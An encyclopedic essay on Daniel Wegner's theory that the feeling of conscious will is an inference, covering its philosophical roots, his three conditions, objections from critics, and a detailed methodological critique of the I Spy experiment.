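# Daniel Wegner's research on the illusion of conscious will, and why people find it threatening

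## What Wegner claimed about the feeling of will

Daniel Wegner (1948–2013) was an American social psychologist who studied how people control their thoughts and actions, and how they come to believe they do. He argued that the feeling of doing something on purpose comes from an inference. A person has a thought, notices an action that fits it, and concludes that the thought caused the action. The feeling arises even when that conclusion is wrong. If this is correct, people can feel that they willed things they never did, and can act without feeling that they willed anything.

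Wegner came from Calgary, Canada. He began a physics degree at Michigan State University, switched to psychology and finished his doctorate there in 1974. He taught at Trinity University in Texas for sixteen years, at the University of Virginia from 1990 to 2000, and then at Harvard. Before he studied the will, he was known for two other lines of research. In one, he asked people not to think of a white bear and found that the effort often made the thought return. In the other, he described how couples and teams divide the work of remembering, so that each member needs to know only who remembers what.

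Wegner published his theory of the will in 1999 in *Apparent Mental Causation*, written with Thalia Wheatley, then his colleague at Virginia. According to the paper, people feel that they have willed an action when a thought comes just before the action and matches it, and no other cause of the action is obvious. Wegner's 2002 book, *The Illusion of Conscious Will*, added many cases from hypnosis, nineteenth-century séances and neurology, and made the argument famous well outside psychology.

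### A feeling and a force

People use the phrase "conscious will" to mean either the feeling of doing something on purpose or whatever in a person causes the action. Wegner thought that we constantly confuse the two. For example, someone who turns down a biscuit feels a small effort of restraint and thinks they are directly observing their conscious mind stopping them from taking it.

Wegner distinguished *phenomenal will*, the experience of willing an action as the person reports it, from *empirical will*, the actual causal relation between a person's conscious thoughts and actions as science would establish it. To learn about phenomenal will, a researcher has to ask the person. If a woman plans a shower, takes one and then says that she never felt she was doing it, nobody is in a position to correct her. To study empirical will, the researcher has to find out whether the action varies with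 the thought, weigh the thought against other possible causes of the action, and ask what caused the thought.

Suppose you come home after dark, think of turning on the hall light, and reach for the switch. You feel that you did it on purpose. Perhaps the thought caused your hand to move. Or perhaps the dark hall triggered a habit, and an unconscious process produced first the thought and then the movement. In that case the thought came before the movement but didn't cause it. You would feel the same either way, so the feeling can't show which explanation is right. In *The mind's best trick* (2003), Wegner argued more generally that nobody can tell from inside, in any given case, whether the thought caused the action or something else caused both.

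Once feeling and doing are separate, they can combine in four ways. Wegner put them in a table, filled in here with the hall light:

| | Feeling of doing | No feeling of doing |
|---|---|---|
| **Doing** | Normal voluntary action: you turn on the light and feel that you did | Automatism: you turn on the light with no sense of having done it |
| **Not doing** | Illusion of control: you think of the light, someone at another switch turns it on, and you feel that you did it | Normal inaction: someone else turns on the light and you feel no part in it |

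Wegner accepted that most of daily life falls into the two "normal" boxes. He was interested in the other two because they suggest that one process produces the action and another produces the feeling. Wegner and Wheatley borrowed a definition from research on animals, in which an action is voluntary if instruction or reward can start or stop it. This avoids an apparent contradiction in the automatism box, since many people would say that an action without any feeling of will is not voluntary. Because the definition doesn't mention feelings, researchers have to observe whether one accompanies the action.

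### Hume and the hidden connection

Wegner named the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) as his clearest forerunner, although he studied Hume on this subject only halfway through his own project. In *Of liberty and necessity*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume defined the will as nothing but a feeling, "the internal impression we feel and are conscious of" when we knowingly move the body or call up a new thought.

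Wegner's claim drew on Hume's account of causation. When one billiard ball strikes another, we see the first arrive and the second roll away, but we don't see a force pass between them. After seeing enough collisions, we expect the second ball to move when the first strikes it, and we say that the first causes the second to move. Hume held that the same is true when we look inward. We find that movements regularly follow volitions, but we don't observe the connection between them.

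Hume made the case more fully in a later work, the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. In the section *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, he asked why the will can move the tongue and fingers but not the heart or liver. If we perceived the will's power directly, he argued, we would also perceive why it stops where it does, but we learn its limits only by trying. He added that an act of will first moves a chain of nerves and muscles, about which the person raising an arm may know nothing, and it is hard to see how anyone could feel a power without knowing what it acts on. His last example was a man just struck by palsy, who tries to move his arm and at first feels as able to do it as any healthy person. Since consciousness never deceives, Hume reasoned, neither man is ever conscious of a power, and both learn what they can move only from experience.

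Wegner agreed with Hume that we infer our own causing and never perceive it, but he rejected Hume's premise that we have no feeling of power. He thought that we do have such a feeling and that it can deceive us. Wegner also needed grounds for thinking that the inference is usually mistaken, which Hume's argument does not provide. That argument applies to every cause, and few people who hear it stop believing that billiard balls move one another. Hume himself called it a matter of common experience that our limbs follow the command of the will.

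### Products without processes

Wegner could turn to psychology for evidence that people get such inferences wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people are aware of the products of their mental processes but have little or no direct access to the processes themselves. For example, people can recall their mother's maiden name at once, but if asked how they found it, they can only say that it came to them. This doesn't trouble people when it concerns memory. But they give fluent answers when asked why they took a job or dislike a neighbour, and Nisbett and Wilson thought that those answers don't come from observing the process either.

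In one of their studies, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and the researchers could only guess why. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had played any part, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

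Nisbett and Wilson proposed that such explanations come from people's general ideas about what causes what, most of which they share with everyone around them, rather than from introspection. A study using a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, supports this better than the stocking study does. The researchers gave the scene to 152 students, cutting one or both of two descriptive passages for some of them. The cuts did not detectably change how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read a description of the baby's messy crib said that it had heightened the effect, and students who had never seen the description predicted much the same. Since both groups gave similar accounts, the accounts most likely came from a common belief about how fiction works.

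Nisbett and Wilson's evidence has weaknesses. They admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they also reported that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. According to *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), their review of earlier research was selective, and their data could not withstand an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what a researcher expects. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but noted that no experimental programme was continuing its work.

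Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are sometimes right about themselves. If a stranger walks up and hits you, you will say that you dislike him because he hit you, and you will be right, because the true cause is also the obvious one. They also granted that people have private knowledge of their own sensations, plans and intentions. When you say that you meant to turn on the hall light, you report something you know, but if you add that this intention moved your hand, you are offering a theory about a process you did not observe. Wegner proposed that the feeling of will comes from a theory of this kind. This extends the 1977 argument, since the experiments with stockings and novels provide evidence about the reasons people give for their judgements, but no direct evidence about what they feel when they move a hand.

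### What the illusion is

Wegner argued that the feeling of will gives us the illusion of knowing directly how our actions are caused. He accepted that the feeling exists and is often right. Suppose a woman thinks of diving into a pond, dives, and says that she consciously willed it. Her listeners assume that she knows the cause directly. Nobody supposes that a tree falling into the same pond includes knowledge of its own cause, and Wegner saw no reason to suppose this of events in the mind. He thought the woman was estimating the cause from the thought and the action she could observe, and he described such estimates as a rough-and-ready guide.

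In the same article, Wegner considered whether all this means that conscious thought does not cause action, and answered, "It does not mean this at all." In his view, thoughts may well cause actions, but showing that they do takes research, and the feeling of will can't replace that research.

Readers often think Wegner claimed more than he did. Audiences at his lectures made this mistake so regularly that he began to end his talks with two lists. The first was what they might have heard him say: thinking does not cause action, planning makes no difference, nobody is responsible for anything, and life on earth is over. The second was what he had hoped to say, that the feeling of will depends on how people interpret their thoughts and actions, and so is not direct evidence that the thought caused the action.

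Wegner's wording was partly at fault, including the word "illusion", which critics later argued over. He and Wheatley wrote that "the will is not a psychological force that causes action." In context, "the will" means the feeling of will, so the sentence denies only that this feeling causes action. Out of context, it sounds as if they are denying that intentions do anything. Harvard University's short summary of his research, *Conscious Will and Apparent Mental Causation*, describes the theory as casting doubt on the common-sense view that conscious will causes action, without specifying which meaning of "conscious will" applies. Wegner also went further at times in the book, writing that the real causes of human action are unconscious. That is a claim about empirical will, and it does not follow from the narrower claim about the feeling.

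### The positions on free will

Much of the argument about Wegner uses terms from an older philosophical debate. *Determinism* is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix every event, including every choice. Hume gave the example of a prisoner on the way to the scaffold, who foresees his death as surely from the loyalty of the guards as from the action of the axe. *Compatibilism* is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Compatibilists usually hold that a choice's freedom depends on how it comes about, for instance on whether it responds to the person's own reasons. *Incompatibilism* is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Some incompatibilists conclude that we have no free will, and others conclude that determinism is false.

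Wegner favoured deterministic explanations, but his claim about the feeling of will does not depend on determinism. Whether or not every event is determined, the feeling could be an accurate or a misleading sign that a conscious thought had caused an action.

*Epiphenomenalism* is the view that brain processes cause conscious experiences, but those experiences cause nothing. The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the sound of a clock's bell, which has no effect on the clockwork that produces it. Critics have often called Wegner an epiphenomenalist. He held that the feeling of willing an action does not cause that action, but he thought it could affect what the person does next. For example, someone who feels that they hurt a friend on purpose may go back and apologise.

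## How the mind is said to produce the feeling of will

In Wegner and Wheatley's theory of voluntary action, one unconscious process produces a conscious thought about the action, such as an intention or an expectation, and another produces the action itself. The person is aware of the thought and then of the action, but not of the processes behind them. When the action follows the thought, the person takes the thought to be its cause, and this inference produces the feeling of will. The feeling is stronger when the thought more clearly seems to have caused the action.

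The diagram also has a double-headed arrow between the two unconscious processes, because they may influence each other. Wegner and Wheatley thought the feeling of will does not depend on whether they do, since nobody can observe that connection in themselves.

This reasoning rests on what statisticians call the third-variable problem. If A regularly comes before B, A may cause B, but some third thing, C, may cause both. For example, day always comes before night but doesn't cause it, because the earth's rotation in sunlight causes both. In the earlier example of the hall light, the third variable was the habit that the dark hall triggered. A scientist who suspects a third variable can run an experiment that changes only A. People can't do this with their own thoughts while they are acting, so they have to go by what they notice.

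Like Hume's argument, the third-variable problem doesn't show that people are usually wrong to think their thoughts cause their actions. If the unconscious processes that produce the thought and the action were unrelated, it would be hard to explain why people so often do what they have just thought of doing. Wegner granted that this match would be remarkable if thoughts didn't cause actions, and concluded that the two processes must often be connected in some way.

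### Priority, consistency and exclusivity

Suppose you are looking at a tree on a windless day, and it occurs to you that a certain branch is about to move. It moves. A little later you have the same idea, and the branch moves again. Wegner and Wheatley thought you would probably feel that you were somehow moving the branch. They argued that we are in the same position with our own arms and legs, because we get ideas of what they are going to do, and then they do it.

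The impression that your thought moved the branch depends on the theory's three conditions. *Priority* means that the thought comes shortly before the action. If the branch moved before you thought of it, you would take your thought for a perception or a memory. *Consistency* means that the thought matches the action. If you thought of the branch and a nearby chicken dropped to its knees instead, the thought would seem irrelevant. *Exclusivity* means that no other cause of the action is apparent. If you noticed that a passing lumberjack had moved the branch, you would think he had caused the movement.

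Wegner and Wheatley drew support for these conditions from research on how people perceive causes among objects, especially the work of the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte. In his experiments, a black square moved up to a red one, and the red one then moved off. Observers had the impression that the black square had launched the red one, but not if the red square started before the black one arrived or waited too long afterward. According to *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality* (2025), a replication of his studies, Michotte found that observers reported launching less often when the red square paused for 70 milliseconds, and not at all when it paused for 154.

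*Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* describes Michotte's view that people see one motion produce another without reasoning about it, much as they see a triangle when shown three suitably placed corners. Wegner called the feeling of will an inference, which suggests it is more like a conclusion. He and Wheatley did not decide whether the feeling is perceived or inferred, and their estimates of the timing depend on which is right.

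Wegner and Wheatley admitted that little was known about how long before an action the thought should come, but they guessed at two possible upper limits. If linking a thought to an action is like perceiving, the limit might be about three seconds. That is roughly how long people see the Necker cube, a line drawing that can appear to face either of two ways, before it flips. If people instead link the two by holding them together in short-term memory, the limit might be as much as thirty seconds, the longest people can usually keep an item in mind without rehearsing it. Neither figure came from measuring the feeling of will. Even the shorter one is about twenty times the pause that abolished Michotte's launching effect, so the mechanism that links thoughts to actions is unlikely to be the one that links moving squares.

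In Wegner and Wheatley's theory, a long-standing plan adds to the feeling of will only if it comes back to mind as the person acts. They imagined a woman who thinks of dumping a bowl of soup on her boss's head, forgets the idea, and does it days later at a quiet dinner party. According to the theory, she would feel little will. Premeditation, which most people regard as the clearest sign that someone meant to do something, therefore contributes less to the feeling than a thought that occurs a moment before the act.

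### Changing one condition at a time

*Self is Magic* (Wegner, 2006) illustrates the conditions with the example of switching on a lamp. Suppose it is getting dark, you think of turning on the lamp beside you, and a second later you do. The thought came just before the action and matched it, and nothing else seemed to be moving your hand, so the theory predicts that you will feel you did it on purpose.

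The feeling of will should be weak when only the timing is wrong. You might think of turning on the lamp, forget about it, and turn it on an hour later while talking to a friend, or you might turn it on absently and think of it only once it is lit. If the timing is right but the thought is different, as when you are thinking about having a biscuit and find yourself turning on the lamp, Wegner expected the action to feel less willed and more like some sort of alien control. If you have the right thought at the right time but someone takes your hand and presses it to the switch, you may discount your thought entirely and feel that you did not will the action, even though you wanted the light on.

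The rival cause can also be something in yourself. Wegner and Wheatley described people who think of eating a large bag of crisps, eat it, and know that they are compulsive crisp-eaters. Because the compulsion also explains the eating, they should feel less will. If they think of leaving the crisps alone and succeed, they should feel an unusually strong sense of will, because the thought seems to have overcome the compulsion.

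The theory's predictions are less clear when the conditions conflict. Wegner and Wheatley accepted that people sometimes claim to have meant an action when they could only have known afterwards what they were doing, so priority is not strictly necessary. Wegner later suggested that the conditions do not simply add up, and that consistency may outweigh exclusivity. He cited experiments by Woolfolk, Doris and Darley, who asked people to judge a man who had shot someone under overwhelming compulsion, either in front of a firing squad or under a drug that made him obey commands. People held him more responsible if they read that he had wanted to do it, even though he would have had to shoot anyway. But those experiments measured how people judge someone else's responsibility, and people may judge their own actions differently. Without a rule for weighing the conditions, the theory makes clear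 predictions only in cases like the lamp, where one condition changes and the others stay the same.

### The comparison with stage magic

Wegner compared the feeling of will to a conjuring trick, using an analysis by the social psychologist Harold Kelley. According to Kelley, a trick has a real causal sequence and an apparent one. In the real sequence, the magician puts a rabbit into a hat while the audience is looking elsewhere. The audience sees only the apparent sequence, a simple and astonishing one in which the magician pulls a rabbit out of an empty hat. For Wegner, "I thought of it and it happened" is an apparent sequence. The real one includes all the brain activity, habits and social pressures that led to the thought and the action.

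A magic trick works only on people who don't know how it is done. Wegner concluded that our own actions can seem magical to us only because we know so little about how we produce them. He said that a robot built to believe in its own magic would also need incomplete self-knowledge.

Wegner (2003), in *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, suggested two reasons why people know so little about their own minds. Watching one's own thinking takes attention away from the thinking itself. People also tend to explain actions, including their own, by looking for a goal and an author, and once they have found an author they often look no further.

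The comparison with magic could mislead, because the apparent sequence in a conjuring trick is always false, whereas Wegner accepted that the feeling of will is often right.

### A separate system for estimating authorship

In later work, Wegner described two systems. One produces actions. The other, which he called *authorship processing*, estimates who did something and produces the feeling of having done it. He compared the first system to a barn and the second to a lean-to beside it.

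Everyone agrees that the feeling of will is sometimes mistaken. Wegner argued that if it were normally a direct signal from whatever caused the action, the mind would need one system for actions with a genuine feeling, another for actions with a false one, and a third to decide which to use. He considered it simpler to have a single system that makes estimates from incomplete evidence, which would be right much of the time and wrong occasionally.

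This version also includes evidence other than thoughts. For instance, people may judge whether they did something partly by how much effort they felt. It also allows for actions that receive little authorship processing. Wegner noted that people scratch an itch or shift in a chair without paying attention to who did it.

Researchers still describe the theory in terms of its three conditions. According to *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, inference alone cannot easily explain some changes in the sense of agency, the current term for the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. In these cases, the feeling depends mainly on whether a movement turns out as the person's brain predicted, which the rival comparator model addresses.

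### What the thoughts and the feeling are for

If thoughts don't have to cause actions, something else must explain why people so often think of an action just before doing it. Wegner proposed that these thoughts are previews, which let people predict what they are about to do and tell others. He compared them to a car's turn signals, which don't turn the car but let other drivers keep out of its way. He gave the example of an angry man in a bar who says he is going to break a pool cue over your head. The warning lets you back down or leave, and both of you may escape injury. Wegner added that if such predictions were accurate enough, nobody could distinguish a system that predicts its own actions from one that intends them.

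The turn signal illustrates the third-variable problem well, since the driver's decision produces both the signal and the turn. But comparing the thoughts that precede actions to turn signals also suggests that those thoughts don't cause the actions, which goes further than Wegner's theory. He wrote that the theory is "mute" on whether they do.

Wegner gave the feeling of will a different role, calling it the mind's compass. A compass doesn't steer a ship, but a pilot may change course after reading it. Similarly, the feeling of will lets people know that an action was probably their own. It helps them distinguish a lamp they switched on from one that flickered on by itself, and remember the difference later.

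Wegner also called the feeling of will an "authorship emotion". He thought it has a bodily quality that the bare judgement "I did that" lacks, and that this quality helps people remember the action as their own. He likened it to the feeling of knowing something or of finding it familiar, because people also learn about the state of their own minds from those feelings. The comparison with emotions is loose, since Wegner admitted that, unlike most basic emotions, will has no standard facial expression, and that nobody had yet tested whether people can recognise the feeling of doing by its quality alone.

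Wegner suggested several reasons evolution might have favoured this feeling. It might help people find work that suits them. Some ants have unusually large heads and spend their lives as doors to the nest, but people have to discover what they are good at, partly by noticing what they have managed to do. The feeling might also lead people to accept responsibility for their actions, which makes it easier for others to influence them through praise and punishment. Wegner acknowledged that such explanations are hard to test and offered his own only as a first step.

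### Zuriff's objections

The psychologist Gerald Zuriff objected that people do many things voluntarily without thinking of them first. He walked to work every morning after breakfast, sometimes with no prior thought or plan, and still experienced the walk as something he was doing. He said the same of every step, and of lifting his leg and bringing it forward. He asked whether each of these movements needs its own matching thought if the feeling of will depends on one.

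Wegner could reply that people feel less will during such walks than Zuriff supposed. Wegner and Wheatley expected someone who absently drives to work on a day off to feel little will. If asked afterwards, Zuriff would say he had walked to work on purpose, but he might be relying on a general belief about walking to work, as Nisbett and Wilson's participants relied on general beliefs to explain their choices. Wegner could also say that one thought, such as "time to go", covers the whole walk. But a twenty-minute walk lasts far longer than even the thirty-second limit, so the thought would have to recur. A better reply might be that authorship processing also uses signals from the moving legs. Steps could then feel voluntary without any thought of stepping, but the feeling would no longer depend only on interpreting a thought as the cause of an action.

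Zuriff's other objection concerns mental acts, such as trying to recall a name or planning the day. People feel that they will these too. Wegner and Wheatley agreed that they do, and used the point to argue that sensations from the muscles can't fully explain the feeling. According to their theory, trying to recall a name feels willed because an earlier thought seems to have caused it. But if that earlier thought also feels willed, a still earlier one must seem to have caused it, and so on without end unless the series reaches a thought that doesn't feel willed. Every willed mental act would then seem to begin with an unwilled thought, which Zuriff found contrary to our experience of ourselves as agents.

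Wegner could accept this. His theory requires a thought to come before the act and match it, but it doesn't require the person to have willed the thought. He held that people do not cause their own wishes, which just come into their heads. Someone may suddenly want to remember a name and then start searching for it, and the search can feel willed even though the wish did not. This stops the regress, although it will not persuade anyone who shares Zuriff's sense of what being an agent is like.

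Consistency is harder to apply to mental acts. The thought of raising an arm is different from the movement, so a person can compare the two. But if you think in advance about thinking of the number seven, you are already thinking of it, so there is no separate thought to compare with the act. Wegner and Wheatley came closest to an answer when they discussed the voices that some people with schizophrenia hear. They drew on R. E. Hoffman's proposal that a thought seems to come from someone else when it doesn't fit what the person is currently trying to think about, as when "Eat the wax fruit" comes to mind during a conversation about the weather. Perhaps, then, a thought needs only to fit a person's current aim to feel like their own. That could explain why most thoughts don't seem foreign, but not why working out a sum feels like an act of will while a daydream on a familiar theme does not.

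## The I Spy experiment

Wegner and Wheatley tested the theory in one experiment, which they called the I Spy study. They reasoned that if the theory was right, it should be possible to make someone feel that they had willed another person's action. The thought would always match the action, and it would always be unclear who had caused it, so only priority would vary. The idea came from the Ouija board, where several people rest their fingers on a pointer that seems to move by itself.

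### What happened on each trial

Fifty-one undergraduates at the University of Virginia, 23 men and 28 women, took part for course credit. Each arrived at about the same time as a confederate, a member of the research team posing as another participant. The two sat facing each other across a small table and put their fingertips on a 12-centimetre-square board on top of a computer mouse. They moved the board together in slow circles, which moved a cursor around a screen both could see. The screen showed a photograph from the picture book *I Spy* of about fifty small toys, including a swan, a car and a plastic dinosaur.

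The experimenter told each pair that the study was about how feelings of intention come and go. They were to stop the cursor about every thirty seconds, and each would then rate how much they personally had intended the stop, regardless of what their partner had intended. They did this by marking a 14-centimetre line that ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop." Wegner and Wheatley converted each mark to a percentage, with 100 for a fully intended stop.

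Both people wore headphones. After thirty seconds of movement, the participant heard ten seconds of music and was told to stop a few seconds into it. The participant also heard one word on each trial, such as "swan". The experimenter said that the words were a mild distraction and that the participant and the confederate would hear different ones. To make this convincing, the experimenter played a little of the tape and asked both what they had heard. The confederate always reported a different word.

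In fact the confederate heard neither words nor music, and on most trials let the participant make the stop. There were 23 of these free trials for the first 17 participants and 32 for the rest. On four other trials, scattered among them, the confederate's headphones played an instruction to head for a particular toy, different each time, and then a countdown to stopping on it about halfway through the participant's music. The participant heard the name of that toy 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

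### The ratings

On average, participants rated forced stops 52 per cent intended and free stops 56 per cent. Ratings of forced stops varied with when the word came. Shepherd (2015), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, gives a mean of 44 when the word came 30 seconds before the stop and 60 when it came 5 seconds before. Ratings were also high when it came 1 second before, but fell again when it came 1 second after.

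Wegner and Wheatley tested whether the ratings rose and then fell across the four timings, and found that they did, F(1, 47) = 5.00. If timing made no difference, a result at least this large would occur about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold. Shepherd describes the sixteen-point gap between 30 and 5 seconds as significant in its own right, but in their 1999 paper Wegner and Wheatley reported a test only of the curve.

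The low ratings for the late word help rule out the simple explanation that people felt responsible whenever a word and a toy matched. The word matched the toy on all four forced stops, so if that explanation were right, the late word should have raised ratings as much as the earlier ones did.

In a convention lecture, Wegner made the stronger claim that people who heard the word thirty seconds early did not feel they had intended the stop. Their mean of 44 doesn't support that, because it is only twelve points below the mean for stops that participants were free to make.

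The data behind the curve are also sparse. The confederate couldn't always force a stop, because the cursor might be far from the toy or just passing it. Wegner and Wheatley excluded those trials, along with any in which the cursor stopped nearer to a different toy. That left between 27 and 40 of a possible 51 ratings at each timing, and only eight participants had ratings for all four timings. Because of these gaps, they couldn't use a standard analysis of variance, so they grouped participants by which ratings were missing and fitted a single curve to all the groups.

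Their method assumes that the ratings were missing at random, but they may not have been. A participant who resisted the confederate's push would have been harder to steer onto the toy, and would probably also have given the stop a low rating. Losing such trials would raise the averages, and could distort the curve if people resisted more at some timings than at others. Nobody knows whether this happened, but with a result this close to the limit, even a small distortion could matter.

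### Whether participants helped to make the stops

The experiment was meant to show people claiming that they had intended a stop that someone else had made. But if hearing "swan" led participants to steer towards the swan, they were partly right to say they had intended to stop there.

Wegner and Wheatley used the free stops to check whether hearing a toy's name drew participants towards it. On about half of those trials, participants heard the name of a toy in the picture, and on the others they heard the name of something absent from it, such as "monkey". When participants had heard a toy's name, they stopped on average 7.60 centimetres from it. When the word named something absent, the corresponding distance was 7.83 centimetres. The difference was not significant (t(50) = 0.86, p = .39). Wegner and Wheatley concluded that the words did not draw people towards the toys, and that participants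 were therefore unlikely to have helped with the forced stops.

The lack of a detectable difference does not prove that there was none, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of how large it could have been. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from stopping about 0.3 centimetres farther from the named toy to stopping about 0.8 centimetres nearer. The words are therefore unlikely to have had a strong and general effect on where participants stopped, but they could have had an effect on occasional trials that the average hides. If participants had gone straight to the named toy on one free trial in ten and ignored the word on the rest, the average distance would have dropped by about 0.8 centimetres, which is roughly at the edge of the interval.

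Participants may occasionally have steered towards the toys they heard named. In interviews afterwards, they often said that they had searched the screen for those toys, though the distances suggest that most people only looked. But Wegner and Wheatley thought that searching for a toy and then stopping on it might have been especially likely to make people feel they had intended the stop.

The free trials also can't show what people did when someone else was pushing. On a free trial, a participant had only the few seconds left after hearing the word to find the swan among fifty toys and start moving towards it. On a forced trial, the confederate was already heading there, and the participant could help just by resisting less or pushing slightly in the same direction. A sensor in the board that recorded the force from each side would have shown whether participants helped in this way.

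### What the participants were rating

Wegner and Wheatley treated the ratings as a measure of the experience of will, but the wording of the scale allows other interpretations. People can allow things on purpose, so "I allowed the stop to happen" does not mean "my partner made the stop". The scale also gave participants no way to report a stop they had tried to prevent.

Zuriff (2005), in *Conscious will and agent causation*, objected that Wegner fails to distinguish conscious will from voluntariness. His objection was to the theory in general, but it also applies to the scale. Someone who lets a partner's push carry the board to the swan cooperates voluntarily without willing that particular stop. They could reasonably mark the low end of the line because they only allowed the stop, or a point further along because they went along with it willingly.

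The word "intended" is a problem too. Suppose a participant hears "swan", finds it and decides to stop there, and the confederate then stops the cursor on it. A high rating would be true, because the participant did intend to stop on the swan, even though the intention didn't cause the stop. *Conscious intention*, a paper about the philosopher Jesse Prinz's theory of consciousness, says the experiment appears to show that people can think they intended an action when they didn't. But the procedure controlled only where the confederate steered, and participants who searched for the toys may well have formed their own intentions.

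In his lecture, Wegner described the rating as a judgment of whether the participant or the other person had stopped on the object. People can answer this question about causes by weighing the evidence, even if they feel nothing in particular. Such answers can differ from less direct measures. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) describes a study in which Obhi and Hall paired people with a computer. An implicit measure did not show the sense of agency that people had with a human partner, yet participants still judged that they had caused the outcome when the researchers told them they had. I Spy had no implicit measure, so its ratings could reflect a feeling, a guess or a mixture of both.

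Participants might also give a stop a high rating because they wanted it. Someone who has been looking for the swan may be pleased when the cursor stops on it, and may therefore call the stop intended.

The ratings of the free stops make the results harder to interpret. Reimer (2020), in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, quotes the philosopher Sven Walter, who pointed out that if 100 means "I intended to make the stop", then stops that people experienced as intended should average 100, not 56. Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, similarly denied that participants had reported stopping the cursor intentionally in the forced stops, because those ratings rose only from about 45 to about 60.

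By that standard, though, participants did not report acting intentionally on the free stops either. Either sharing the board weakened their feeling of will even when they chose the stop, or the scale measured that feeling poorly. Either way, the ratings are better evidence of differences between the timings than of whether anyone had the full feeling of having acted.

### Reimer's joint-action argument

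Reimer thinks that when participants were asked how much they had intended a stop, they may have judged how much their own pushing had contributed to it, rather than their thoughts. He argues that this is the more likely reading because both people kept their hands on the board and moved it together throughout. As Walter had noted, people in a joint action constantly respond to each other's cues. The participant and the confederate therefore probably both did some of the pushing, whether a stop was forced or free.

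In that situation, a participant who felt the board move towards the swan could not tell whether the partner was heading there or only following, and so could not be sure how much of the movement was their own. Reimer concludes that any illusion participants had was probably about how much their hand had done, not about whether a thought had moved the cursor.

He contrasts this with Wegner's story about playing a video game in a toy shop. Wegner moved the joystick while a monkey hopped over barrels, then found that the machine was only showing a demonstration. Critics, including Walter, had replied that Wegner really did move the joystick and was wrong only about its effects. Reimer accepts that reply but does not think it can simply be repeated for I Spy, where the mouse worked properly and the uncertainty came from the other person's hand.

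Reimer's account explains why the averages for free and forced stops were so close, and why both were near the middle of the line. He also argues that people normally know whether they intended something, so the fact that participants did not rate the stops at 0 or 100 supports his account. This second argument is weak because it relies on averages. A mean of 52 could include many people who were sure they had made the stop and many who were sure they had not.

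Research on shared actions gives some support to the idea that a person's sense of their own part depends on how the work is divided. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* reports that people feel more joint agency when they coordinate their actions. It also describes an experiment in which a leader pressed a button to start a task and a follower then acted, and neither seemed to feel agency over the final outcome. In I Spy, nobody told participants how the work was divided. Wegner and Wheatley noted that there are things "we" do, apart from what "you" or "I" do, but participants rated only their own intention.

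Nahmias suggested studying people who coordinate their movements for a living, such as ballet dancers and synchronised swimmers. They often know what a partner is about to do just before the partner does it, so their thoughts precede and match another person's actions. If they feel some control over those actions, that would support Wegner's account without researchers having to deceive participants.

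*Virtual Co-Embodiment* (2019), a study of two people sharing control of one virtual body, lists I Spy among cases in which people feel agency over what someone else does because it closely matches what they already intended to do. Reimer would dispute the phrase "someone else", since the participants were also moving the board.

### Why the timing matters

Wegner's best reply is that his theory depends only on the effect of timing. The same people used the same line to rate the same kind of stop, and the main difference was when they heard the word. They may have taken the question to be about the push of their hand, or marked the middle of the line when they weren't sure, but they would presumably have done so at every timing, which would not make the ratings rise and then fall.

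This is a good answer to doubts about the overall level of the ratings. It also means Reimer has to explain why a word would change people's judgement of their own push. If the word made them push more, their ratings were partly accurate. If it only made them think they had pushed more, then a thought had changed their estimate of their own part in an action, which is close to what Wegner claimed. The remaining disagreement would be about whether they took the cause to be the thought or the hand, which the scale didn't measure.

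The reply is weaker against explanations in which the word changed what participants wanted or did. Someone who hears "swan" five seconds before the stop has time to look for it, decide they would like to stop there and give way to a push toward it. If they hear the word thirty seconds before the stop, they may have lost interest by then, and if they hear it one second after, it is too late to affect what they do. Participants who agreed with the stop, or helped slightly to make it, could therefore produce much the same curve as the theory predicts.

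Changing the interval also changed when the word came relative to the music, which was the signal to stop. Since the forced stops came about halfway through ten seconds of music, the 5-second word arrived at roughly the moment the music started. The 30-second word came long before, while the pair were still circling. A word that arrives with the signal to stop may sound like a suggestion about where to stop, even if the experimenter has described the words as a distraction. This could partly explain the lower ratings at 30 seconds. However, the 1-second word, which came during the music, also produced high ratings, and suggestion would explain those only if people could act on it very quickly.

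Wegner and Wheatley concluded that a well-timed thought can create the experience of will, even when it cannot have caused the action. "Strengthen" would fit the figures better than "create", because the ratings were already around 44 when the timing was poor. The claim that the thought could not have caused the action also depends on participants not having helped to stop the cursor. The free stops make this likely on most trials but don't establish it. Shepherd concludes more modestly from this and similar research that some aspects of the experience of acting are malleable. He adds that visual experience is also malleable but still generally accurate.

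### Later versions

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of I Spy as of late 2026, so the evidence for the curve still comes from the original students. Later experiments also put an outcome in someone's mind beforehand, but they use different tasks.

*Cortical information flow during inferences of agency* describes one such task, which thirty people with an average age of 21 did at Utrecht University. In the task, which resembles a slot machine, strings of letters alternate rapidly on a screen, the participant presses a key when a cue appears, and the word "red" or "blue" replaces the strings. Beforehand, the participant either has the goal of producing one of the colours or sees a prime, a stimulus that brings a colour to mind. The result may or may not match that colour, and participants learn that the computer could have produced it. In research of this kind, people report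 more agency when the outcome matches a prime, but the effect is larger when it matches a goal.

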